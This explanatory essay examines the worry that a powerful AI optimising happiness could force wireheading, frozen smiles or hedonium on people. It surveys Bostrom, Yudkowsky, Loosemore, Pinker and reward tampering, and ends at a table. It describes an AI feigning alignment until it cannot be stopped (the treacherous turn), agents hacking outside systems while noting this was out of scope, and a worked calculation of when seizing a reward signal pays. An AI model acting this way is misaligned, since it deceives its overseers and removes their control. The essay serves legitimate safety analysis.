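# The worry that AI could force artificial happiness on all living beings

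## What the worry is and the ideas it rests on

Forced contentment is a feared outcome of advanced AI in which a powerful system imposes an artificial good feeling on beings who did not choose it. The worry belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. It also draws on much older arguments in moral philosophy about whether feeling good is all that makes a life good. People usually raise it as an objection to the seemingly harmless instruction to make people happy.

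Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagine a machine far better than any human at achieving its goals, whose programmers tell it to maximise human pleasure. The programmers define pleasure by the neuroscience of the day, which holds that a sensation becomes pleasant only when small regions of the brain, the "hedonic hotspots", add a "pleasure gloss" to it. The machine could cure diseases and end poverty, which would take decades and yield moderate, interrupted pleasure. Or it could use drugs, surgery or nanotechnology to put the maximum gloss on everything that everyone feels. Altering people's brains scores higher on the programmers' measure of pleasure, so a machine that ranks its plans by that measure alone will do it.

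The case rests on two large assumptions. The first is that a machine could be powerful enough to operate on a whole population without anyone being able to stop it. The second is that its goal would be exactly the one the programmers wrote down. The machine would not have to be malicious or even conscious.

### Objective, optimiser and proxy

An objective is a rule that gives every possible result a score. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search for anything. The optimiser was the person who went through possible designs until one held water. Most image-recognition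 networks aren't optimisers either. A training process searched for settings that gave few errors, and the finished network classifies pictures without doing such a search.

A machine that optimises for happiness differs from one that tends to make people happy, because only the optimiser searches for ways of raising the happiness score that nobody had thought of.

Nobody can measure happiness directly, so designers have to give the machine a measurable substitute, called a proxy, such as smiles, ratings or activity in some part of the brain. A proxy works well as long as it rises and falls with happiness. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent trained to reach doors in a maze. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, but every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" are rewarded equally. In a new maze with blue doors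 and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go for either.

In the maze, the agent may have learned the wrong goal even though the reward was right. In the happiness cases, the designers usually write the proxy, such as smiles, into the objective themselves. Either way, the AI can end up pursuing something its designers didn't intend, but the happiness cases are worse in one respect. The maze agent departs from its designers' intentions only if someone happens to repaint the doors, whereas a powerful optimiser can itself break the link between smiles and happiness. It has reason to do so, since smiles may be much easier to produce without happiness than with it.

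### Four outcomes

Writers on the subject often run together four results that differ in who is left alive and what, if anything, they feel.

One version of the worry is that AI could produce the outward signs of happiness without the feeling. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) recalls suggesting in 2001 that an AI should learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language and treat it as a reward. He concedes that such a machine might alter humans so that they express more happiness. The best-known illustration, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a population whose facial muscles are fixed in a smile. These people would be otherwise unchanged, but they would have lost control of their faces and could be feeling anything, including terror.

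Signs of happiness could also continue after humans are gone. In AI 2027, a fictional scenario of the near future, an AI kills humanity in 2030 and later fills office-like rooms with bioengineered creatures that are to humans what corgis are to wolves. They sit all day "excitedly approving of everything", because approval satisfies some of the drives that the AI's predecessor acquired. It satisfies those drives whether or not the creatures enjoy it, and the scenario leaves open whether they do, so even someone who cares only about pleasure has no reason to welcome this outcome.

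The opening case ends with the wireheading of existing people, which means stimulating them to produce reward directly instead of through the things that normally bring it. Everyone survives, and if the technique works, everyone feels intense pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm describe two versions. If the machine makes every sensation pleasurable, people might go on walking and talking, but a broken leg would feel as wonderful as a reunion, and they could no longer use pleasure to judge how their lives were going. If it adds pleasure only to a single experience that is easy to supply, such as lying motionless on the ground, people would also stop walking and talking.

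A machine can also alter people's moods or desires, rather than their pleasure, until they are content with whatever they have. Muehlhauser and Helm describe this outcome for a machine whose goal is to satisfy human desires, and they give two reasons why rewriting the desires would work better than fulfilling them. One person's preferences are often inconsistent, so they can't all be satisfied. Preferences also conflict between people, so giving one person what she wants means denying it to somebody else. The machine could avoid both problems by making everyone want only to lie quietly on the ground. Muehlhauser and Helm cite the philosopher David Chalmers, who warns against an AI that "ensures that our values are fulfilled by changing our values".

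Here too everybody survives, and they may feel nothing stronger than a mild calm. But they have lost their former aims, and with them the point of view from which they would have objected. If an outside observer asked, they would sincerely say they approved, which makes this outcome harder to recognise than a ward full of people with electrodes in their heads.

Finally, the machine may replace living beings with matter that feels pleasure, which some writers call hedonium. In Muehlhauser and Helm's version, it covers its surroundings with tiny digital minds, each running one maximally pleasant experience in a loop. No one now alive would still exist. The new minds would feel as good as anything can, assuming they feel at all, and would have lost nothing, because they never had anything else. Muehlhauser and Helm also consider a broader definition of pleasure, as anything that works as a reward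 signal. A machine pursuing pleasure in this sense would build trillions of minds that each raise a number as high as it will go. If these minds feel nothing, the result is again outward signs of pleasure without the feeling, but with no one left who could feel anything.

An AI told to maximize pleasure could act very differently from one told to maximize human pleasure, as some made-up figures show. A hundred people whose pleasure is typically 6 on a scale from 0 to 10 have a total of 600. Better medicine, work and company might raise the average to 8 and the total to 800. Stimulation could bring everyone to 10 and the total to 1,000, which is the maximum if the objective counts only those hundred people. But if the objective counts pleasure wherever it occurs, and the resources that support a hundred people could run ten thousand small minds at 10, the total could reach 100,000. Under that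 objective, keeping the hundred people alive would waste material.

### Pleasure, happiness and wellbeing

Whether any of these outcomes is bad for the people in it depends on what is good for people. To discuss that, we need to distinguish between three terms.

Pleasure is the narrowest of these ideas. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes two accounts of what makes a sensation pleasant. On the phenomenal account, pleasantness depends on how the experience feels. On the attitudinal account, a sensation is pleasant if the person who has it is pleased to be having it. The difference matters for the outcomes above because a machine would have to produce a particular feeling on the first account, but on the second it could leave people's sensations as they are and make people glad of them. On that second account, stimulating people and altering what they favour begin to look like the same operation.

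"Happiness" is a looser term. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, people ordinarily use the word for a passing state, often a feeling of contentment, while philosophers more often apply it to a whole life. Psychologists tend to measure contentment or satisfaction with life by asking people about it. An instruction to maximise happiness therefore leaves open much of what a machine should aim for. In *Happiness maximizer*, the alignment writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes how people usually revise such a goal under criticism. They start with smiling faces, then switch to pleasure, happiness, "true happiness", and finally telling the machine to do what we mean. Each new goal is more plausible but less specific about what to program.

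Wellbeing is what is ultimately good for someone, not just good as a means to something else. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) gives wealth as an example of something valuable only for what it brings. Philosophers commonly follow Derek Parfit (1984) in sorting theories of wellbeing into three families. These families differ sharply on how good life is for a hypothetical person whose hedonic hotspots a machine has kept at full activity for forty years. Nobody asked her beforehand, and she lies still, feeling intense pleasure without a break, while the machine feeds her.

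Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasure chiefly by its intensity and duration, and by both measures a life of intense, lasting, artificially induced pleasure would be close to the best a human being could have. John Stuart Mill gave hedonists a way to resist this conclusion. He held that some pleasures are of higher quality than others, so no amount of bare sensation can equal the pleasure of reading Shakespeare. A long-standing objection is that if something other than pleasantness makes the higher pleasures better, then pleasantness is not all that counts, and Mill has given up hedonism.

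Desire theorists hold that a person's wellbeing consists in getting what she wants, whether or not she feels or knows that she has it. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a key feature of these theories is that something adds to a person's wellbeing only if she desires it. On this view, if the woman still wants, beneath the pleasure, to bring up her daughter, her life is going badly. But if the machine has rewritten her so that she wants only the stimulation, a theory that counts only present desires implies that her life is a complete success.

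Desire theorists have faced a version of this difficulty. Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates, every morning, a strong desire for more of it, which the addict can always satisfy without giving anything up. If we simply add up satisfied desires, the addiction counts as a benefit, which is hard to believe. One response is to give priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to become an addict. This works for the drug because the addict still has those desires. It works less well for the woman if the machine has rewritten those desires too, since the theorist must then explain why her earlier desires should outrank her current ones.

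An objective list theorist holds that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people even if they bring no pleasure and nobody wants them. On this view the woman's life is poor because, although pleasure may well be on the list, she has almost nothing else from it. Perfectionists, who think things belong on the list because they develop human nature, would add that she exercises hardly any human capacity. Critics usually object that the objective list view is elitist, because it allows a philosopher to overrule a contented person about her own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a theory of wellbeing has no direct moral implications, so someone can think a life is poor and still forbid anyone to interfere with it. By the same reasoning, a hedonist can think stimulation is the best thing for her and still condemn the machine for forcing it on her.

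Some recent work on alignment tries to avoid choosing a single theory of wellbeing. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which argues that AI should actively support human flourishing, proposes treating flourishing as an interplay of elements from hedonic and perfectionist theories. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019) prefers a five-part measure from psychology (positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement) and argues that several of Bostrom's examples would plainly fail it. That looks right for the example of a frozen smile. But an optimiser needs a score, so somebody still has to decide how much achievement is worth how much positive emotion, and how to measure each. A sufficiently powerful machine might also fake all five parts, though that would be harder than faking one.

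These theories all concern a single life, but replacing everyone with pleased matter also raises the question of how to add lives together. Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing across all beings. It gives no priority to beings who already exist, so creating a new happy being can make up for the loss of an existing one. A total utilitarian who accepts hedonism would prefer the ten thousand small minds in the example to the hundred people, but one who accepts an objective list theory doesn't have to, because a mind running one experience in a loop has no friends and knows nothing.

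### Two routes to the same place

Forced contentment could result from a badly specified objective. Designers who want people to flourish might give an AI a proxy for flourishing, and the AI would then achieve only the proxy. Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation, which means meeting the letter of a goal in a way that the people who set it would reject. A participant in *Superintelligence 12*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, contrasts it with "design by fools", in which the machine does what its makers ask, but their request was clearly bad.

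Forced happiness could also come about because someone chose it. Philosophers still defend hedonistic utilitarianism, as Muehlhauser and Helm point out. If a designer who accepts it builds a machine to maximise pleasure, and the machine does so, the designer has not misspecified its goal. The machine might also make the choice itself. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom report the suggestion that more intelligent AIs would also be more moral than humans, which would leave humans in a weak position to object to their decisions. But Muehlhauser and Helm define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments, which implies neither honesty nor openness to moral argument. A machine's ability to fill the world with pleasure would therefore not be evidence that it should.

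The routes call for different precautions. Checking a machine's plans against its designers' intentions could catch a bad proxy, but it would not stop a plan that the designers sincerely wanted. It is also not always clear which route is being followed. Many people would agree in the abstract that pleasure is what matters, then recoil from the case of the woman in the bed. Muehlhauser and Helm take that kind of recoil as a sign that people never valued only pleasure, in which case the instruction was a mistake. A determined hedonist will answer that the recoil is mistaken and that the machine correctly followed an instruction whose implications the people who gave it had not understood.

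## How an instruction to make people happy could go wrong

Stories about wishes that come true in the wrong way are much older than computers. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then found he couldn't eat. *Superintelligence 12* traces the idea's use for AI back to Jack Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands", in which robots protect people so thoroughly that nobody is allowed to do anything. When one man resists, the robots operate on his brain to make him content. Muehlhauser and Helm quote the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1984 that the wider the range of methods we leave to a servant, the more we expose ourselves to accidents.

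### Smiling faces and a literal genie

The modern argument began as a reply to Hibbard's proposal that AI learn to recognize happiness in people and treat it as a reward. In his 2001 article *Super-Intelligent Machines*, he wanted engineers to teach this skill to fairly simple machines first, then hard-wire the result into much more capable ones as their basic emotional values. Hibbard intended this as a safety measure and described the resulting attitude as unconditional love for all humans.

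Yudkowsky responded in a 2008 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He asked how a recogniser trained on photographs of smiling people would classify a tiny picture of a smiley face. If it counted the picture as a smile, a machine with enough power could fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces, since each would earn the same reward as a smiling person and use far less matter. He compared this to a story, possibly apocryphal, about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. The network did well on the researchers' photographs but failed on others. The researchers' tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days and the rest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

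Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky was assuming an absurdly poor implementation. He argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that no human confuses a molecular drawing with a happy person.

In his 2008 blog post *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky replied that greater accuracy wouldn't solve the problem. The recogniser is like the maze agent that had only seen red doors. The rules "a happy person is present" and "this pattern of curves is present" may fit every training photograph equally well, and then even a more powerful learner can't tell from the photographs which rule was intended. People reject the molecular faces because they care about the people behind the smiles, and the photographs don't contain that reason.

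Hibbard was right about molecular smiley faces, because an engineer who has heard of them can add pictures of them to the training set and label them as worthless. But a paralysed face, a good actor and a person on a drug would each need their own label, and so would cases nobody has yet imagined. Hibbard's use of voices and body language helps a little, since a machine would have to fake several signs at once. By 2014, he accepted that such a machine might alter people so that they express more happiness.

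Muehlhauser and Helm extended the problem from smiles to whole theories of morality. They ask the reader to imagine a "Golem Genie", named after the golem of Jewish folklore that does exactly what its owner tells it. The genie says it will return in fifty years for a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. Given hedonistic utilitarianism, it produces the tiny looping minds described earlier. Given a principle of minimising suffering, it kills every human painlessly, because that is the surest way to end human suffering. Moral philosophers have found an ugly implication in every theory so far, and the genie would act on those of whichever theory it was given.

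The genie is dangerous because of two properties, which Muehlhauser and Helm call superpower and literalness. Superpower is the ability to reshape the world by methods nobody expects, and literalness means that the genie recognises only precise specifications of rules and values. They expect a very powerful AI to have both. They argue that common sense is a set of psychological adaptations that evolved in human beings, and that an artificial mind need not have them. Their argument covers only future machines whose goals assign values to states of the world. It excludes the reinforcement learners of their day, which pursue only reward and might seize control of the reward itself.

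### Bostrom's patched instructions

Bostrom sets out the argument as a series of events in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the philosopher John Danaher retells it for IEET, a technology think tank. Programmers tell a machine to make people smile. They imagine it telling jokes, because human habits of thought keep other methods from occurring to them. The machine, which lacks those habits, finds jokes slow and unreliable, so it paralyses everyone's facial muscles into a permanent beaming smile.

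So the programmers change the instruction to "make us smile without directly interfering with our facial muscles." The machine follows it by stimulating the part of the brain that controls those muscles.

The programmers now tell the machine to make people happy instead of making them smile, and it implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains. Bostrom adds that a machine able to copy minds into computers might do even better by giving the copies a digital drug, recording a minute of the resulting ecstasy and replaying it for ever, which he calls a bliss loop. He warns that these examples are a small sample, and that there may be other solutions people cannot yet think of.

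Forbidding interference with facial muscles keeps the goal of making people smile but rules out one way of achieving it, so the machine uses the next-easiest way. A programmer who works like this has to foresee every bad method, because the machine can use any that the programmer missed. Replacing smiles with happiness changes the goal itself. The result is less bad in at least one respect, because the people with electrodes in their heads feel pleasure, whereas those with frozen faces might feel terror.

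Bostrom shows that three instructions fail and invites the reader to expect the same of the fourth, but this can't prove that every instruction fails. Yudkowsky gives a reason for that expectation in a passage that Danaher quotes. He argues that getting a goal system 90 per cent right does not secure 90 per cent of the value, just as dialling nine of the ten digits of his phone number does not reach someone who is 90 per cent like him. He imagines aliens who share nearly all human values but have a much weaker sense of boredom, and who might spend most of their computing power replaying one perfect experience with tiny variations.

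The phone number example suits his argument because a number with one wrong digit is useless. Many other things tolerate small errors. A cake with a little too much sugar is still edible, and a government that neglects one public good usually still supplies others. How much a small error in an AI's goal matters depends largely on how far the AI will go to raise its score.

### The argument in five premises

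Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a critical talk about Bostrom's book, takes his general case for danger apart premise by premise. The narrower argument about happiness can be taken apart in the same way:

1. The system's objective scores happiness or the signs of happiness.
2. The system optimises that objective hard.
3. The highest-scoring state that the system can reach is an artificial one.
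4. The system can impose that state on people.
5. Nothing else in the system's goals, and nobody overseeing it, stops it.

If all five premises are true, forced contentment follows. Critics dispute the premises, and some object to how many there are. In remarks reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), the psychologist Steven Pinker complains that people who worry about AI string together "one dubious assumption after another". Suppose each premise has a 90 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it. The whole argument then has a 59 per cent chance of being true. If each has a 50 per cent chance, the total falls to about 3 per cent. But the premises support one another, so it would be misleading to consider their chances separately. For example, a system strong enough to impose electrodes on everybody is probably also good at optimising and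 hard to oversee.

**The AI's goal is to maximise happiness or signs of it.** Nobody is known to have given a powerful AI the single goal of maximising happiness, and a participant in *Superintelligence 12* argues that nobody sensible would. He says people attend to their needs for food, warmth, family and friends without combining them into one number, and that a well-designed mind would do the same. Another participant replies that human minds are messy because they evolved, and that someone writing a mind from scratch could give it a single objective that worked well.

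The premise that an AI would be told to make people happy is more plausible if it includes training an AI to pursue narrower stand-ins for happiness. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu lists user approval and engagement among the things AI companies now optimise their models for. Approval, like a smile, is a sign of happiness. A company can optimise for it without ever deciding that approval is what matters, so the premise is more likely to come true this way than through a programmer instructing an AI to "make people happy".

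**It optimises that objective hard.** Suppose there are 1,000 possible plans for making people smile. Of these, 999 use jokes, company and so on, and score at most 8. The other paralyses people's faces into a smile and scores 10. A weak system that compares ten plans at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding paralysis. One that compares 500 has a 50 per cent chance, and one that compares all 1,000 will choose paralysis every time. All three systems have the same objective, so designers who test only the weak one could easily conclude that the objective is safe.

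Bostrom doubts that it would help to build a machine that satisfices, meaning that it stops once a result is good enough. A machine told to make a million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made a million, so it may go on making more, or build an enormous computer to check its count. If the programmers let it stop at 95 per cent certainty, it might still reach that level by a method they would dislike. Similarly, a machine told to "make everyone at least fairly happy" could satisfy the instruction with electrodes just as well as with good schools.

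Still, satisficing removes the constant pressure towards extreme plans, and researchers have looked for ways to use this. In 2016 Jessica Taylor described a design called a quantilizer, which ranks the plans that people might plausibly propose and picks one at random from the best few. If people would propose a disastrous plan one time in a million, and the machine chooses from the best 1 per cent, it can pick a disaster at most one time in ten thousand. But it does only somewhat better than people do, which puts a company that uses it at a disadvantage if its competitors don't accept the same limit.

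**The highest-scoring state the system can reach is artificial.** Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the general reason in a 2014 comment that *Superintelligence 12* cites. If a system controls many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those, they may hate the result. A machine that is scored on smiles per person has no reason to leave people able to frown, speak or move their faces. If removing those abilities raises the score even slightly, it will remove them.

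Given enough technology, the premise is close to certain if the objective is smiles. If the objective is pleasure, it depends partly on whether a brain can sustain intense pleasure indefinitely, a biological question for a later section. The word "reachable" also matters, because a system that can only send text messages can't give everyone electrodes, so its highest-scoring option might be flattery. The premise also weakens as the objective gets richer, because faking becomes harder compared with helping.

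**The system can impose it.** According to IEET's summary of the wider case, Bostrom relies here on what he calls the first mover thesis, the claim that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over every other intelligence. Sceptics doubted this years before he published. In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2008 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, one reader predicted many AIs of varying ability, each with a reason to keep any of the others from racing ahead. Another asked what an AI below human level could do against one far above it. The answer depends on how large the gaps in ability are and how quickly they open up, and the two readers were in effect assuming gaps of different sizes.

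A contributor to the online discussion *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* argues that people will build systems that pursue goals because such systems get things done. Once those systems outsmart humanity, the contributor says, everything depends on their goals, whether that takes a day or a hundred years. This underrates the importance of time, because over a hundred years people could see early versions of the outcome, such as a clinic whose patients never want to leave, and change course. But a machine might not need to overpower anybody, since a government or an employer could use a system with no power of its own to impose a contentment treatment on people in its care.

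The last premise is that neither the machine's other goals nor people would stop it. A rule against operating on anyone without consent would forbid the electrodes as Bostrom describes them, though a machine might then try to make people more willing to consent. People can also test the machine before they give it any power. Bostrom's answer is the treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well while it is weak because misbehaviour would get it switched off, and pursues its real goal once nobody can stop it.

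A treacherous turn is possible in principle, but Danaher warns that accepting this makes it very hard to learn whether a machine is safe. If a treacherous machine would also behave well in tests, then no amount of good behaviour can reassure anybody. An argument that no test result could count against deserves suspicion. The problem is smaller if researchers can examine a machine's internal reasoning, since a machine that is hiding a plan has to represent the plan somewhere.

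### Would it not know what we meant?

The best-known objection to the argument is that its premises leave out a safeguard, since a machine clever enough to rewire every brain on Earth would surely also understand that nobody wanted it to.

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, a 2014 paper by the AI researcher Richard Loosemore, argues at length that an AI that forced happiness on people would be reasoning incompetently. The nanny of the title is an AI whose programmers told it to make people happy, and it decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. It carries on even though people scream at it to stop and it knows enough about psychology, language and history to see that its makers never intended this. It also knows that programmers make mistakes, and that its reasoning and its written goal could both contain errors. A competent reasoner would doubt a conclusion that contradicted thousands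 of things it had good grounds to believe.

Loosemore argued that this could happen only if the machine treated whatever it concluded from its goal as infallible, a strange assumption he called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. Such a machine, he argued, would also act on absurd conclusions about engineering and strategy, so it would never become powerful enough to threaten anyone. He thought that a workable AI, unlike Muehlhauser and Helm's genie, would have a concept of happiness made up of thousands of weak constraints operating together, so that no single line of code could override the rest.

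In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker calls scenarios such as dopamine drips and galaxies full of smiley faces self-refuting. He says they assume that people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also assume that a machine able to work out how to rewire brains would make elementary mistakes about what people mean. He argues that interpreting a speaker's intentions in context is part of intelligence, so engineers could not forget to install it.

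A participant in *Superintelligence 12* illustrated the objection with a machine told to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or otherwise disturbing the world. If the machine can't correctly understand "without killing people", the participant argued, there is no reason to think it can correctly understand "make ten paperclips". On this view, people who worry about such instructions assume that the machine understands just enough of each one to be dangerous.

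Bostrom had anticipated the objection. He wrote that the machine may understand that the programmers did not mean this, but its final goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. It would use its knowledge of what they meant only as a means to that goal. For instance, it might study their intentions so that it could pretend to share their aims until it was strong enough to stop pretending. One of the Overcoming Bias readers had made the same distinction, writing that the issue was not whether a machine could determine what humans want but whether it would care.

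Two quantities show where the two sides disagree: *S*, the score an action gets on the objective as written, and *M*, the degree to which it fulfils what the programmers meant. Suppose the drip has an *S* of 10 and ordinary help has an *S* of 7. When people scream, the machine learns that the drip has a very low *M*. If it maximises expected *S*, this information doesn't change its choice, unless the screaming people are likely to switch it off. But if it tries to maximise *M* and is unsure what *M* is, it uses the screams as evidence about *M* and stops.

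Loosemore assumes that the machine will treat a gap between *S* and *M* as an error. It is an error for the programmers, but it is one for the machine only if the machine aims at *M*, and whether it does is the point in dispute. Similarly, evolution gave people a sex drive because sex leads to children, but people who learn this go on using contraception, and they do so without misunderstanding evolution or reasoning badly.

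The reply shows that the scenario is not self-refuting. Pinker had conceded the main point a few years earlier, in a passage that *Superintelligence 12* reproduces. Arguing that clever machines would have no urge to seize power, he wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". If so, a machine could be smart without wanting to do what its makers meant.

The reply does not answer a weaker form of the objection. Engineers who can build a machine with an excellent grasp of *M* have every reason to use that grasp in its goal, and it would be odd for them to write a crude *S* instead. On Overcoming Bias, a reader suggested a machine that works out what its programmers really wanted and does that. Another correctly objected that somebody would still have to program that function, but this makes the problem one of engineering rather than logic, and it does not mean that the engineering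 will fail.

Some philosophers object to the word "care". The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* criticises Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares for dismissing the question of whether the chess program Stockfish wants to win. It argues that predictions about what a machine will do depend on whether it really wants anything. That seems wrong here. Stockfish beats people whether or not it wants to, and a machine that selects actions by *S* would likewise install the drips.

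### What language models change

Large language models learn from an enormous body of human writing before anyone gives them a task. When Muehlhauser and Helm wrote, it was natural to picture a programmer defining happiness for a machine that had no concept of it. Language models can explain why a person who asks to be happy isn't asking for brain surgery, and they can follow instructions that aren't precisely specified. Loosemore's guess that a capable machine would represent a concept through many weak constraints has held up well as a rough description of neural networks.

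It is usually easier to recognise something than to construct it. In *no77e s shortform*, the forum writer no77e calls it hopeless to write down a reward function that captures human values, but less hopeless to use tools that read a language model's internal workings to find those values inside it.

Some critics go further and say that language models have made this picture obsolete. Brown, in *Screaming in a windowless van*, relays an argument that the paperclip maximiser belongs to the era when researchers trained systems purely by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a reward. Such systems did have something like a single aim, but they reached stable strategies only in small, closed worlds such as video games, because the training they need grows with the size of the world. On this argument, nobody could train a maximiser for the real world from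 scratch.

Companies now, however, start with a language model that already knows a great deal about the world, then train it further with reinforcement learning. The rewards include the approval and task-completion rates that Acemoglu describes, so this training can add a tendency to pursue a high score.

Acemoglu cites the case of OpenAI's agents, which hacked outside systems. In written reasoning quoted in reports, the agents acknowledged that the exploit was "outside intended scope", but they also wrote that the task was impossible and that their peers were doing the same, and concluded that they should continue. Taken at face value, this reasoning shows that a machine can recognize what its makers meant and proceed anyway, which Loosemore and Pinker thought too foolish for a capable system.

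One reported passage is weak evidence. A model's written reasoning may not determine its actions, and these agents were trying to finish a task, not to make anyone happy. Language models also do what people mean in a great many ordinary conversations, which Loosemore could fairly cite in his favour. In the Korea Times article itself, Acemoglu concludes that there is no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if companies train and monitor them better, and he blames the narrow measures for which companies optimise them. He accepts something close to the first two premises for today's systems and doubts the last.

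### Pinker and Alexander in 2026

The dispute reached a wider public in the autumn of 2026, after Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote AI 2027, challenged Pinker to a public debate on 20 September. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined, saying that debates reward showmanship, and repeated that most AI doom scenarios are preposterous, "beginning with the AI paperclip maximiser". According to a Chinese report on the letter, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, he thinks these scenarios confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. He also admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He takes unconstrained AI agents seriously as a danger, and wants careful safety engineering backed by independent oversight, liability and human control.

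These safeguards all concern the last of the five premises. In 2018, Pinker answered that a clever machine would understand its instructions. His practical advice in 2026 relies much more on people being able to stop the machine.

In an open letter, Alexander answered an argument by Pinker that bears on whether a machine could impose anything on people. Pinker denies that intelligence is a single quantity that can rise without limit. He holds that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. On this view, a machine with the goal of keeping eight billion people in bliss would first have to run many experiments on brains, which people might detect.

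Alexander replies that each generation of GPT models has been better than the last at practically everything. He cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in models' scores on benchmarks from grammar to software engineering. *scott aaronson and steven pinker debate ai scaling* records a 2022 argument between Pinker and Alexander, in which Pinker's side was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders and Alexander's by its abilities. Alexander has so far been more accurate about whether models would keep improving, but he has not shown that a smarter machine could skip the experiments.

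If abilities do rise together, that also supports Pinker's argument, because a machine good enough at neuroscience to rewire brains will probably also be very good at understanding what people mean. The more one accepts Alexander's evidence, the less likely Muehlhauser and Helm's literal genie becomes. But that evidence covers only what models can do, not what they aim at, so it doesn't weaken Bostrom's reply.

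In the scenario at the centre of the latest round of the debate, the machine deceives its makers rather than misunderstanding them. Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) opens with the ending of AI 2027, in which a machine waits until its makers believe they have solved alignment, brings them prosperity for a while and then kills them. Such a machine understands human intentions well enough to fake loyalty, so its intelligence is no reassurance. Pinker notes that Alexander puts the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire on the exchange, Robbins (2026) finds that both men think the machine is dangerous and needs regulation, and disagree only about its nature.

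## Wireheading a machine and wireheading a person

Muehlhauser and Helm left machines that pursue only reward out of their argument. They thought such a machine might never become superintelligent, because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware. But companies now train AI partly by reinforcement learning, so reward-seeking machines need a closer look. Such a machine might do what is usually called wireheading, a word people use for three different things.

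Wireheading originally meant a person or animal stimulating its own brain. In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner gave rats a lever that sent current into their brains, and the rats pressed it compulsively. According to The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies* (2021), the science fiction writer Larry Niven coined the word "wirehead" in a 1969 story, "Death by Ecstasy".

AI researchers usually use "wireheading" to mean a machine taking control of its own reward signal. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes a chess program that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent program will try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one will alter its sensors so that they always report the maximum reward, and will no longer need to play chess. The machine need not feel pleasure. In his 2014 survey of the subject,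 *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy knew of no way to make a computer feel pleasure in the human sense.

Wireheading can also mean a machine stimulating people because their happiness is its reward signal. Yampolskiy describes machines that could "wirehead humanity to be perfectly happy with the universe as it is" and collect reward without doing any difficult work. This idea is older than the word. In Herbert W. Franke's 1963 novel *The Orchid Cage*, machines built to maximise human happiness remove people's organs, many of which only cause pain, until only disembodied pleasure centres remain.

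Some writers use the term "wireheading" more broadly. Yampolskiy includes counterfeiting money and copying exam answers. An article in The Next Web includes a kitchen robot that is rewarded for the amount of cleaning fluid it uses, so it pours the fluid down the sink. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses a narrower term, "reward tampering", for an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward. The kitchen robot isn't tampering, because its meter correctly records the fluid and the fault lies in what the designers chose to measure. Rewiring the meter would be tampering. Rewarding the robot for a clean floor instead would stop it from wasting fluid, but a robot that can rewire a fluid meter can probably rewire a dirt detector too.

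### When seizing the signal pays

Suppose a warehouse machine receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, depending on how well it sorts parcels. Sorting earns it 0.7 a step. It could instead spend ten steps breaking into the computer that issues the reward, earning nothing during that time, and then collect 1.0 a step. If the machine takes *H* future steps into account, sorting earns 0.7*H*, and breaking in earns *H* − 10 when *H* is at least 10.

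| Steps considered | Honest work | Seizing the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 10 |
| 33 | 23.1 | 23 |
| 34 | 23.8 | 24 |
| 100 | 70 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 990 |

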